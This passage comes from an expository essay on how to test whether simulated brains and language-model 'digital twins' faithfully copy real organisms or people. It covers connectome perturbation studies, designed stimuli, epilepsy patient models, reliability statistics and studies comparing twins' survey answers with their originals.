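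The model's poor fit could have come from its estimates of the connections' strengths and signs, so Randi and colleagues replaced these with the values that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling by routes missing from the wiring diagram.

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. To see how much this mattered, the team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that largely lacked this kind of release. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. In 53 pairs, a signal that was reliable in normal worms was absent in the mutants.

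The neuron RID is a clear case. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, while in the mutants the responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons run through single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

Some of the mismatch may come from the model's other assumptions, such as those about timing. But Randi and colleagues also found, without using a model, that a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection. The atlas also predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms better than the wiring-based model did, so perturbation data can improve a model as well as test it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, by another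 team, compares the measured map with a simulated one for a core group of neurons that control movement.

The atlas is a limited standard for judging an individual copy. It averages over many worms, and the size and even the direction of a response varied between worms and between trials. The worms were immobile during the recordings, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible slow them to a fifth of normal speed or less. Signaling by drifting chemicals may also matter less in mammals, whose brains are much larger.

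A difference in the tests helps explain why wiring predicted so much in the fly and so little in the worm. The fly tests mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied reflexes. The worm test asked for the size of the response in every pair of neurons that the team could measure, including pairs with no known role in any reflex. Relying on a simulated mind in unfamiliar situations is closer to the worm test, because nobody can know in advance which circuits a new question will involve.

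### Stimuli designed by the model

Researchers can also disturb a brain through the senses, and a model can help them choose the stimulus. In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing natural images, and trained a network to predict the responses. For a chosen neuron, they adjusted the pixels of an image to maximize the network's predicted response, then showed the image to the same mouse and recorded the same neuron.

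The designed images excited the neurons significantly more than the comparison images did. Many of the designed images had more complicated shapes than the simple striped patches that neurons in this area respond best to, according to the standard textbook account.

This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs. The procedure searches a vast number of possible images for the most extreme prediction, and a flawed model's most extreme predictions are likely to contain its largest errors. If the network had relied on shortcuts that work only in ordinary photographs, the search would probably have produced images that were predicted to excite the neuron strongly but didn't.

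Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo obtained similar results in monkeys the same year. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, they designed images that made neurons in a later visual area more active than natural images did. They also partly succeeded in driving one group of neurons while keeping its neighbours quiet.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues extended the approach to people and sentences in *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (2024). They fitted a model to brain scans of people reading 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should produce very strong or very weak activity in the brain's language areas. The new sentences produced the predicted activity in people whose scans weren't used to build the model. This is good evidence about what human language areas have in common, but not about any one reader.

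To test whether a model captures a particular person, researchers could search for the stimulus on which two models disagree most. They could build one model from the stroke patient's records and the other from the records of people like her. They could then ask her the questions that produce the most disagreement while she can still answer, because questions on which the models agree can't show whether her own data made any difference.

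### Personal brain models in epilepsy surgery

Doctors already use models of individual patients' brains in research on epilepsy surgery. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille developed a method called the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help them locate it.

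The modellers divide the patient's brain into regions and use MRI scans to estimate how strongly they are connected. Each region in the model follows equations that can produce seizure-like activity. Software adjusts how excitable each region is until the simulated seizures resemble those recorded by electrodes in the patient's brain. The most excitable regions are the model's estimate of where the seizures begin. The modellers can also remove a region from the simulation to see whether the simulated seizures stop.

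*Delineating Epileptogenic Networks Using Brain Imaging Data and Personalized Modeling in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, published by Jirsa's group in 2023, studied 53 past patients. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the model identified. Agreement with doctors is a weak standard because doctors can be wrong about where seizures start, which is one reason operations fail.

The outcomes of surgery are better evidence. Of the 53 patients, 25 had had an operation. In those whose seizures stopped, about 3% of the regions that the model identified lay outside the removed tissue, compared with about 41% in those whose seizures continued. We would expect this pattern if the model is right and the remaining regions kept causing seizures. But the group is small, and the surgeons did not choose what to remove as a test of the model. A larger operation is also more likely to include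 any given region, and it might stop seizures whether or not the model is accurate.

A randomised trial can separate these explanations. The French trial EPINOV, which was under way when the 2023 study appeared, was expected to include 356 patients. It compares operations planned using the model with operations planned in the usual way. If patients in the first group did better, that would validate the method for its intended use of helping surgeons find the source of seizures. It would not be evidence about the patient's preferences or memories, which the model doesn't represent.

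Surgery is a perturbation test that doctors can perform only once on each patient, and only for the patient's benefit. Nobody could silence parts of the stroke patient's healthy brain to check a copy of it, but her stroke was itself a disturbance. If someone had emulated her brain beforehand, researchers could damage the same area in the emulation and compare its new difficulties with hers. A match would support the way the emulation models movement or speech. It would be much weaker evidence about how she weighs a longer life against dependence on others, since the stroke may not have affected the circuits behind that judgement, or may have left her unable to express it.

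### Synthetic brains with known answers

Nobody knows the true value of every connection in a living brain, so even a good experiment can't show exactly which parts of a model are wrong. The Carboncopies Foundation aims to avoid this problem with its Brain Emulation Challenge. It generates synthetic brains, computer models whose makers know every cell and connection, along with the kinds of data a laboratory might collect from them. Contestants use the data to reconstruct the synthetic brain, and the organisers compare the reconstruction with the original. The foundation hopes to do for brain emulation what shared datasets such as ImageNet did for image recognition.

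If the three-neuron circuit were a synthetic brain with u set at 0.9, a contestant who estimated 0.1 could match its resting activity perfectly and still score poorly. The organisers could also see whether the error arose in tracing the wiring, estimating the strengths or choosing the equations, and they could silence any neuron or combination of neurons as often as they liked.

The challenge had produced no scores by the spring of 2026. The Carboncopies Foundation presented the design at a neuroscience conference in November 2025 and wrote in December that the launch was approaching. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published after the March announcement, still describes the challenge as under development.

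The foundation also plans to supply synthetic brains for the Memory Decoding Challenge, a related contest that offers $100,000 to the first team to read a non-trivial memory, or some other learned function, from a static map of synapses. Experts have not yet agreed on what counts as non-trivial. A synthetic brain would at least settle whether a contestant had read the memory correctly, because its makers would know what they had taught it.

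A synthetic brain can contain only what its makers thought to include. If they had built a synthetic worm before Randi and colleagues' experiments and let its neurons communicate only through synapses, a reconstruction method that ignored drifting chemicals could have scored perfectly on it, then failed on the neuron RID in a real worm. Testing on more synthetic worms built the same way would not have exposed the mistake, because the makers and the contestants would have shared it.

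A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because a method that can't recover a simple artificial circuit from clean and complete data is unlikely to recover a real one from a damaged scan. The organisers could make a pass more meaningful by commissioning synthetic brains from several teams with different views of biology, and by including mechanisms that contestants haven't been told about. Contestants would then have to notice that something was missing from their models, as Randi and colleagues did. But people would still choose the hidden mechanisms, so a method that passed would need testing on a living worm or fly before anyone used it on a human brain.

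## Evidence from behaviour

Researchers can also put a simulated brain in control of a body and watch how it behaves. In the video that Eon Systems released in March 2026, a simulated fruit fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The behaviour looks lifelike. Whether it is good evidence that the simulated brain is faithful depends on how much of it that brain produced.

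### The fly in the video

Eon's engineers assembled the fly from published components. They connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints and a shape based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the brain model and from the brain model to the body. The brain model mostly determines what the fly does and when, while the body's own software computes the movements.

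| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What the body's software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A speed signal from one type of neuron | The leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | A signal from two types of steering neuron | The changes in stepping that turn the body |
| Grooming | A response to virtual dust and a command to groom | The movements of the front legs |
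| Feeding | A response to sugar and a signal to the mouthparts | The eating movements |
| Escape | A response to approaching objects | Nothing yet |

A living fly has more than 1,000 *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon reads only a few of them, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each affects the body. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The simulated fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

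Andregg, Eon's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal". He argued that if such a simple brain model can produce recognisable behaviour, the wiring must hold much of the necessary information, which would make emulating larger brains more feasible. He also acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace the real motor neurons. The company's technical post claims less, describing the fly as a platform for research and demonstration and warning against treating it as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

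The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the body's software already controls balance, walking and grooming. It can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a clean step, so the body might still move like a fly if a random number generator replaced the brain. The virtual world was also so simple that only one action may have been possible at each moment. The foundation wants evidence that the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during a task and when there is no task.

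The foundation is right that the video can't show whether the brain model is accurate. The experiments on living flies by Shiu and colleagues remain the better evidence for that model. But some uses don't require a model to match the firing of every neuron, and the foundation itself allows that steering a body through ready-made routines may be acceptable. Eon's underlying question of how much behaviour the wiring can produce by itself is also worth asking. To answer it, researchers have to change the wiring and see whether the behaviour changes too.

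### Putting a different brain in the same body

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon's was. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged that the fly isn't a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

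In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a roundworm to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network. They trained the network to turn the worm's neural activity into the leg movements of a real fly. The virtual fly walked, even though the wiring came from an animal with no legs.

The paper's reviewers agreed with its warning but wanted better controls. The team had suggested that a random network would do as well as the worm's, and one reviewer asked them to test this. Another reviewer pointed out that worms produce rhythms too, so the training might have used a real property of the worm's wiring. The same reviewer asked whether anything in the results would have revealed that the model was meaningless if the team had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly.

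Minnick and colleagues did run such controls when they put their untrained network in a virtual body. They sent 20 simulated flies through nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources. When the team gave each neuron different partners but kept its number of connections and their signs, the flies reached only 18%. A random walk reached about 7%.

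A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the wiring can navigate. The network supplied only one number, the *valence*, which set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show what the wiring contributes to the valence, not that it computes the turn.

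In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system to find out how much this mattered. The rebuilt fly performed worse than the original, but the real wiring still did much better than the shuffled wiring. This advantage disappeared when Muñoz Arias fixed the valence at +1. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32. The last column is for a fly without the main cells of its *mushroom body*, a region involved in learning about odours.

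| | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom-body cells removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sets the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| The valence is fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the steering rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. The original comparison therefore tested whether the wiring produces one large enough positive number.

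Muñoz Arias also tested what the wiring does without such help, using one female and one male connectome. Sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated fly extend its proboscis in all five runs with each connectome. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons countered the push, and this reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. But the wiring never held the body upright or coordinated the six legs well enough to walk. In these models, at least, wiring alone produces reflexes and commands, but not the walk that made Eon's video so convincing.

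Comparisons with shuffled wiring can also mislead when researchers use only a few shuffles. If the wiring makes no difference, the real network has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all five shuffled networks in a set, and the same chance of scoring lower than all five, so it will fall outside their range one time in three. Muñoz Arias treats a single result of this kind as only an indication.

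The choice of settings can even reverse the result. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled how the fly's mushroom body learns odours. The model with the real wiring was more accurate, by 0.09, than a version with some cells' outputs mixed up, both when the two shared settings that suited the real wiring and when each had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, the model with the real wiring was less accurate by 0.09. At the most realistic value of one setting, it failed to learn at all. Since living flies do learn, the fault must lie in the model. Other findings held under every method of choosing settings, including the benefit of having separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment.

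### Block's table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block set out the general worry about behavioural evidence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length, and after each remark the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. The programmers could even give it the personality of a particular person, such as Block's aunt, and it would answer as she might just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

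The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the table. If a questioner can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that the machine was impractical, but his argument was about what intelligence means, so the machine only had to be logically possible. The reply is still a good one for someone deciding whether to trust an actual copy, because a machine that copes with a long, open-ended conversation can't be relying on a complete table.

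A simulation could quite feasibly pass a narrow test using stored answers. After the male fly's connectome came out in September 2026, programmers connected it to video games. One of them made it play Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music. According to Mineault, the program's author said that it was overtrained on one track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes how another developer mapped the simulated neurons' activity to the controls of the shooting game Doom. Flies have no neurons for firing a shotgun, so the player's behaviour depends on that mapping as well as on the wiring.

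A model trained to imitate a person also doesn't need Block's table. It learns patterns that each cover many possible conversations, so it can give sensible answers to questions it has never seen. But the patterns may differ from the reasons behind the person's answers. Suppose the stroke patient's emails show her turning down offers of help year after year. A model could learn that she refuses help, when she does so because she hates being a burden on her children. The two explanations predict the same answer to almost every question in her emails, but they differ on whether she would move into a care home to spare her children the work of looking after her.

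A tester who suspects that a model has learned the wrong pattern can therefore ask about the care home, but a model can also learn wrong patterns that the tester never thinks to check. Open-ended conversation helps because it covers topics nobody planned. It rules out a stored table fairly quickly, but it rules out a wrong pattern only if it happens to reach a case where that pattern gives the wrong answer.

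### A battery of tests for one person

Linssen and Koene (2025), of the Carboncopies Foundation, propose a more systematic approach in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They assume for the sake of argument that someone will eventually emulate a human brain. Every such emulation would involve compromises to limit cost, such as how finely to divide time or how much detail to include in each neuron. They want a set of tests that shows how each compromise affects the person.

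Some of the tests measure activity inside the emulation: how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, how closely in time neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. A time step that is too coarse would show up in these measurements as artificial synchrony.

Most of the other tests come from psychology clinics. To test working memory, the examiner reads out letters and the person responds whenever a letter matches the one, say, three places back. In the Stroop test, the person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink's colour. Other tests cover planning, mental rotation of objects, language, social understanding and dexterity. The proposed battery also has a personal part, with questions about particular memories and tests of the person's expertise. A violinist's emulation, for instance, might have to play the violin.

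On all of these tests, the emulation's score should match the original's, whether high or low. If the original has dyslexia, Linssen and Koene expect the emulation to have it too. An emulation that reads fluently would be a less faithful copy, even though it would score higher on the reading test.

An unusual weakness shared by the emulation and the original person can be especially good evidence that the emulation is faithful. Suppose the original has a difficulty with numbers that affects one person in 20. An emulation that had captured nothing individual about the original would have the same difficulty by luck about one time in 20, but it would often match an average score because average scores are common. A shared pattern of several unrelated strengths and weaknesses is better evidence still, since few people have the whole pattern. The tester has to make sure that nobody programmed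 the weaknesses in after reading the original's medical file.

The same caution applies to memories, because a language-model twin could describe the patient's wedding accurately from an email she wrote about it. A better question would be about something that she and her sister remember but neither ever wrote down. If an emulation built from a brain scan answered several such questions correctly, that would be hard to explain unless it had captured some of her memories.

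Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". There is no agreed list of tests, and nobody knows which ones are essential, which overlap or what score is good enough. Researchers generally cannot work out what a pattern of spikes means, so a match in the spikes may leave out something important. The tests also need checking, for example by splitting a test in half and seeing whether the same person does equally well on both halves.

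Waking up as an emulation might also change anyone's needs and goals. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately afterwards. A mismatch in personality a year later could be a fault in the copying or how the original would have reacted to the same experience.

For the stroke patient's doctors, the battery's most serious gap is that it mainly measures abilities. Two sisters with similar memories and the same scores on every test of planning and language could still disagree about a feeding tube. Passing the battery may also be unnecessary for some purposes. A language-model twin of the patient would fail the network tests but might still predict her choices well. The battery is necessary to claim that an emulation is faithful to the whole person, which is more than her doctors need.

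### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers have agreed on what counts as a failure, such as an answer that the original would firmly reject. If the copy fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the copy fails at most about 1% of the time. The table is based on five minutes per trial.

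| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without any failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The last row would take one tester well over a year of full-time work. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to reach the same standard.

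This calculation doesn't suit questions that the original doesn't always answer the same way. Testers can instead ask whether the copy disagrees with the original much more often than she disagrees with herself. They put each question to her twice and to the copy once. If they will accept at most m more disagreement, and she disagrees with herself at a rate d, the number of questions is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2d(1 − d) / m²

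The first number limits the risk of accepting a copy that is worse by the full margin to 5%. The second gives a copy that is exactly as consistent with her as she is with herself an 80% chance of passing. If d is 20% and m is 2 percentage points, then

n = 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0004 ≈ 4,950

She would have to give about 9,900 answers, which at five minutes each takes 825 hours. She would need fewer if the copy tends to disagree with her on the same questions on which she disagrees with herself. If the two comparisons gave different results on 20% of questions, rather than the 32% that the formula assumes, she would need to give about 6,200 answers. Widening the margin to 10 percentage points would reduce the number much more, to about 400 answers (two for each of 200 questions), which would take 33 hours.

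A copy can pass this test while making unacceptable errors. The program that orders soup for Ana every day disagrees with her 20% of the time, while two of her own choices disagree 32% of the time. If on one day in six the program instead ordered something she would never eat, its total disagreement would rise to only about 33%, which is within 2 points of that 32%.

The average can also hide where the errors are. If 2% of the questions concern life support, a copy could get all of those wrong and still stay within the margin, as long as it matched her own consistency on the rest. Testers who care about life support need enough questions on that subject to assess it separately.

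### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers have long faced this problem with software that keeps aircraft in the air, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, confirming that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't establish such reliability in a practical amount of time.

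They also considered having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but different teams can make the same mistake. Showing that they almost never do would take as much testing as the original problem required. Voting among several copies of one person has the same weakness, especially if one company made them all from the same records.

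In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed how little confidence a clean record can justify. Someone who starts with no firm opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. So a copy that has passed 30,000 trials has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000. A hospital might take decades to consult it that many times, but a computer program that consulted it once a second would reach that number in a little over eight hours.

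Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for confidence, including the record of similar systems, the quality of the design process and mathematical proof. They found that these could help, but not enough to justify the most extreme reliability targets. Anyone who claims that a simulated mind almost never fails must therefore have had strong reasons to believe it before the behavioural tests began.

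### When new cases differ from the tests

All of these figures depend on the trials being a random sample of the cases in which people will use the copy. Suppose a copy passes 30,000 everyday questions, and people then use it for a mixture in which 1% of the questions are of a kind that the tests never included. If it gets half of those wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the bound of 1 in 10,000 calculated from the tests.

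The trials also have to be independent. A tester could generate 30,000 questions by rewording each of 300 questions a hundred times. A copy that misunderstands one of the 300 will probably fail most of the rewordings of that question, so the effective number of trials is much closer to 300 than to 30,000, and the bound is nearer 1 in 100.

Testers may prefer to search for the questions the copy is most likely to get wrong. They will find faults much faster and can learn which subjects to keep away from it. But this doesn't measure how often the copy fails in ordinary use, because ordinary questions aren't chosen to be difficult. To measure that too, testers also need a random sample of ordinary questions.

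The stroke patient's doctors want one answer, so they might accept a failure rate of 1 in 10, and 29 questions would be enough to support it if they resembled the decision about the feeding tube. Most people never face such a decision while they are well, so the tester would have to describe imaginary illnesses to a healthy woman, and what she says she would want may differ from what she would choose once ill.

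## Evidence from language-model copies of real people

Researchers have asked thousands of people and their language-model twins the same questions. These twins are the only simulated people anyone has compared with their originals on a large scale.

A developer usually makes a twin by putting a person's interview transcript or survey answers into a language model's prompt, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters through further training. Researchers test the twin by comparing its answers with answers from the person that the model wasn't given. In the best studies, they also measure the person's self-agreement by asking the same questions again, usually about two weeks later.

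### Two large tests

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story, work and views. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test, played five games for real money and participated in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to those in the interview.

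The latest version of the study, from November 2026, uses the model Claude Opus 5.5. These are its results on the General Social Survey:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
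| The same data, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Demographic facts predicted participants' answers hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview was much more useful, even though it contained the answer to only about one question in ten. For about four in ten, it contained clues to the answer. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work.

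The other large test uses a public dataset. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. It held back 17 tasks, of which 16 were classic experiments on how people make decisions. In the other, people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a given price. The last session repeated these tasks to measure how closely people's answers matched their earlier ones.

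Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, the participants' own repeated answers scored 81.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Random guessing scores this high because near misses earn partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83% for that question. The participants showed 15 of the effects the experiments were designed to produce, and the twins reproduced 8 of those 15.

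### What a normalised score can hide

Researchers often report a *normalised score*, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's self-agreement. Toubia and colleagues report 87.7% on this measure. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues became known for its 85% figure, which is easy to mistake for the share of answers the twins got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is a normalised score and covers only questionnaires and set tasks.

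A simple case shows what the ratio means. Suppose a woman has a settled answer to each of many yes-or-no questions, but 10% of the time she gives the other answer, because she is tired or misreads the question. Two of her own answers to the same question agree if both are settled or both are slips:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A perfect copy would slip as often as she does, so it would also match her 82% of the time. A predictor that always gave her settled answer would match her 90% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.90/0.82, or 110%.

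Even a score of 100% isn't proof of a perfect copy. Suppose a predictor never slips but is wrong about her settled answer on some questions. If it is right about a share s of them, its accuracy is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives her settled answer | 90% | 110% |
| A perfect copy, including the slips | 82% | 100% |
| Never slips, but is wrong about one settled answer in ten | 82% | 100% |
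| Gives most people's answer, which is hers on 70% of questions | 66% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 61% |

A predictor that is consistently wrong about a tenth of her views gets the same score as a perfect copy. In this example, a predictor with a normalised score of 85% would be wrong about a quarter of her settled answers and would score only five points higher than assuming she agrees with most people.

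A more informative measure is how far a twin gets from a simple guess towards the person's self-agreement. In the study by Park and colleagues, the twins built from interviews and surveys have a normalised score of about 92%, but always choosing the most common answer gets about 75%. The twins cover 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that guess and self-agreement, or about two-thirds. This is still an achievement, though it sounds less impressive than 92%. Toubia and colleagues' twins cover 56% of the distance from random guessing to self-agreement, but random guessing is a much easier baseline to beat.

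### Matching the average without matching the person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared the Twin-2K-500 twins with harder baselines. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person.

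| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's full record improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about the person, and by no significant amount over giving it demographic facts alone. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the people they copied.

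The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point in both cases, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. The full records did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 it is still low and accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

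Twins can look much better when researchers take one person at a time and correlate the twin's answers with the person's across questions. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that taxes should be higher, so a twin that knows nothing about the person will also do well. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across questions and across people for several models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Those across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

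Twins can even reproduce the result of an experiment without predicting how individuals answer. People tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than in terms of gains. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference was 0.76 standard deviations in the Twin-2K-500 participants and 0.94 in their twins. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between the person's answer and the twin's was 0.003, so the twins did not predict which people were unusually cautious or bold.

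Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The correlations may be low in part because a person's single answer to an unfamiliar puzzle is partly chance. The highest correlation was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. So a good average result doesn't imply good individual predictions, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues also calculated that a study that recruited only 90% of its intended participants couldn't use these twins to make up for the missing 10%.

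*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) is the study closest to the stroke patient's case, because it used people's everyday writing. The researchers gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words each on average, and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to new experiences, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average. Drawing scores at random from the general population's distribution gave an error of 0.68, so the posts seemed to give GPT-4 a lot of information about these people.

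But two smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, were off by only 0.47 without seeing any posts. Most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well by assuming everyone was. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but 1.1 for the least open quarter. Low average error was therefore no evidence that a model had learned anything about individuals.

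The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the patient's twenty years of emails would contain far more than 870 words. More text might help, although it didn't consistently reduce errors in this study. Her doctors could run the same check by repeating their questions without giving the model her emails.

Twins can copy both a person's answers and their style. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick which of four replies a particular person had written. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote of human judges. Across the whole benchmark, models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory. If a twin uses the patient's favourite expressions, her children could trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

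### Overly rational choices

Some of the twins' errors go in the same direction. In one experiment, Toubia and colleagues described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. So at least 43% of the twins that accepted the vaccine were copies of people who refused it.

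Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in five other models, whose twins refused the vaccine between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In another task, people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next. The best strategy is to always guess the more likely one. Every model's twins did this, but only about 30% of people did. The twins are also too accurate on factual questions. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of Toubia and colleagues' twins gave the correct answer, 54. Their originals' guesses depended on whether the experimenters had first mentioned a high or a low number.

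The vaccine result matters most for the stroke patient, because it concerns a medical choice with a risk of death on either side. In a separate experiment, the twins approved of a doctor's decision to operate whether or not the operation succeeded, while people judged the doctor more harshly after a failure. Toubia and colleagues suggest investigating whether twins trust the medical profession more than people do. If the patient's twin chose the feeding tube, her doctors would have to ask whether the answer reflected her wishes or such a bias. A refusal would go against the bias, but that alone wouldn't make it reliable. The vaccine figures don't show whether the few twins that refused were copies of people who also refused.

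Better models and more data haven't solved this problem. In the games played for real money, Park and colleagues' twins built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The fine-tuned model's error was 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value but not how they act when something is at stake.

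Famous experiments can also make twins look more human than they are, because language models are trained on text about those experiments. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. Peng and colleagues' twins did this in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

Twins may also struggle to represent a person at a particular time. Zhang and Ma tested them on surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, with and without telling the models the date and what was happening. One model, Gemma 4, was between 78.4% and 78.8% accurate whether or not it had this information. A twin built from twenty years of emails could therefore mix opinions the patient held at different ages, even if the emails were dated.

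### Richer data and newer models

Defenders of twins can point to much better results than those of Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues repeated the test of whether a twin resembles its original more than it resembles a model given no information about the person. Twins built from demographics failed, matching the person 61% of the time and the uninformed model 75%. Those built from interviews and surveys passed, matching the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64%.

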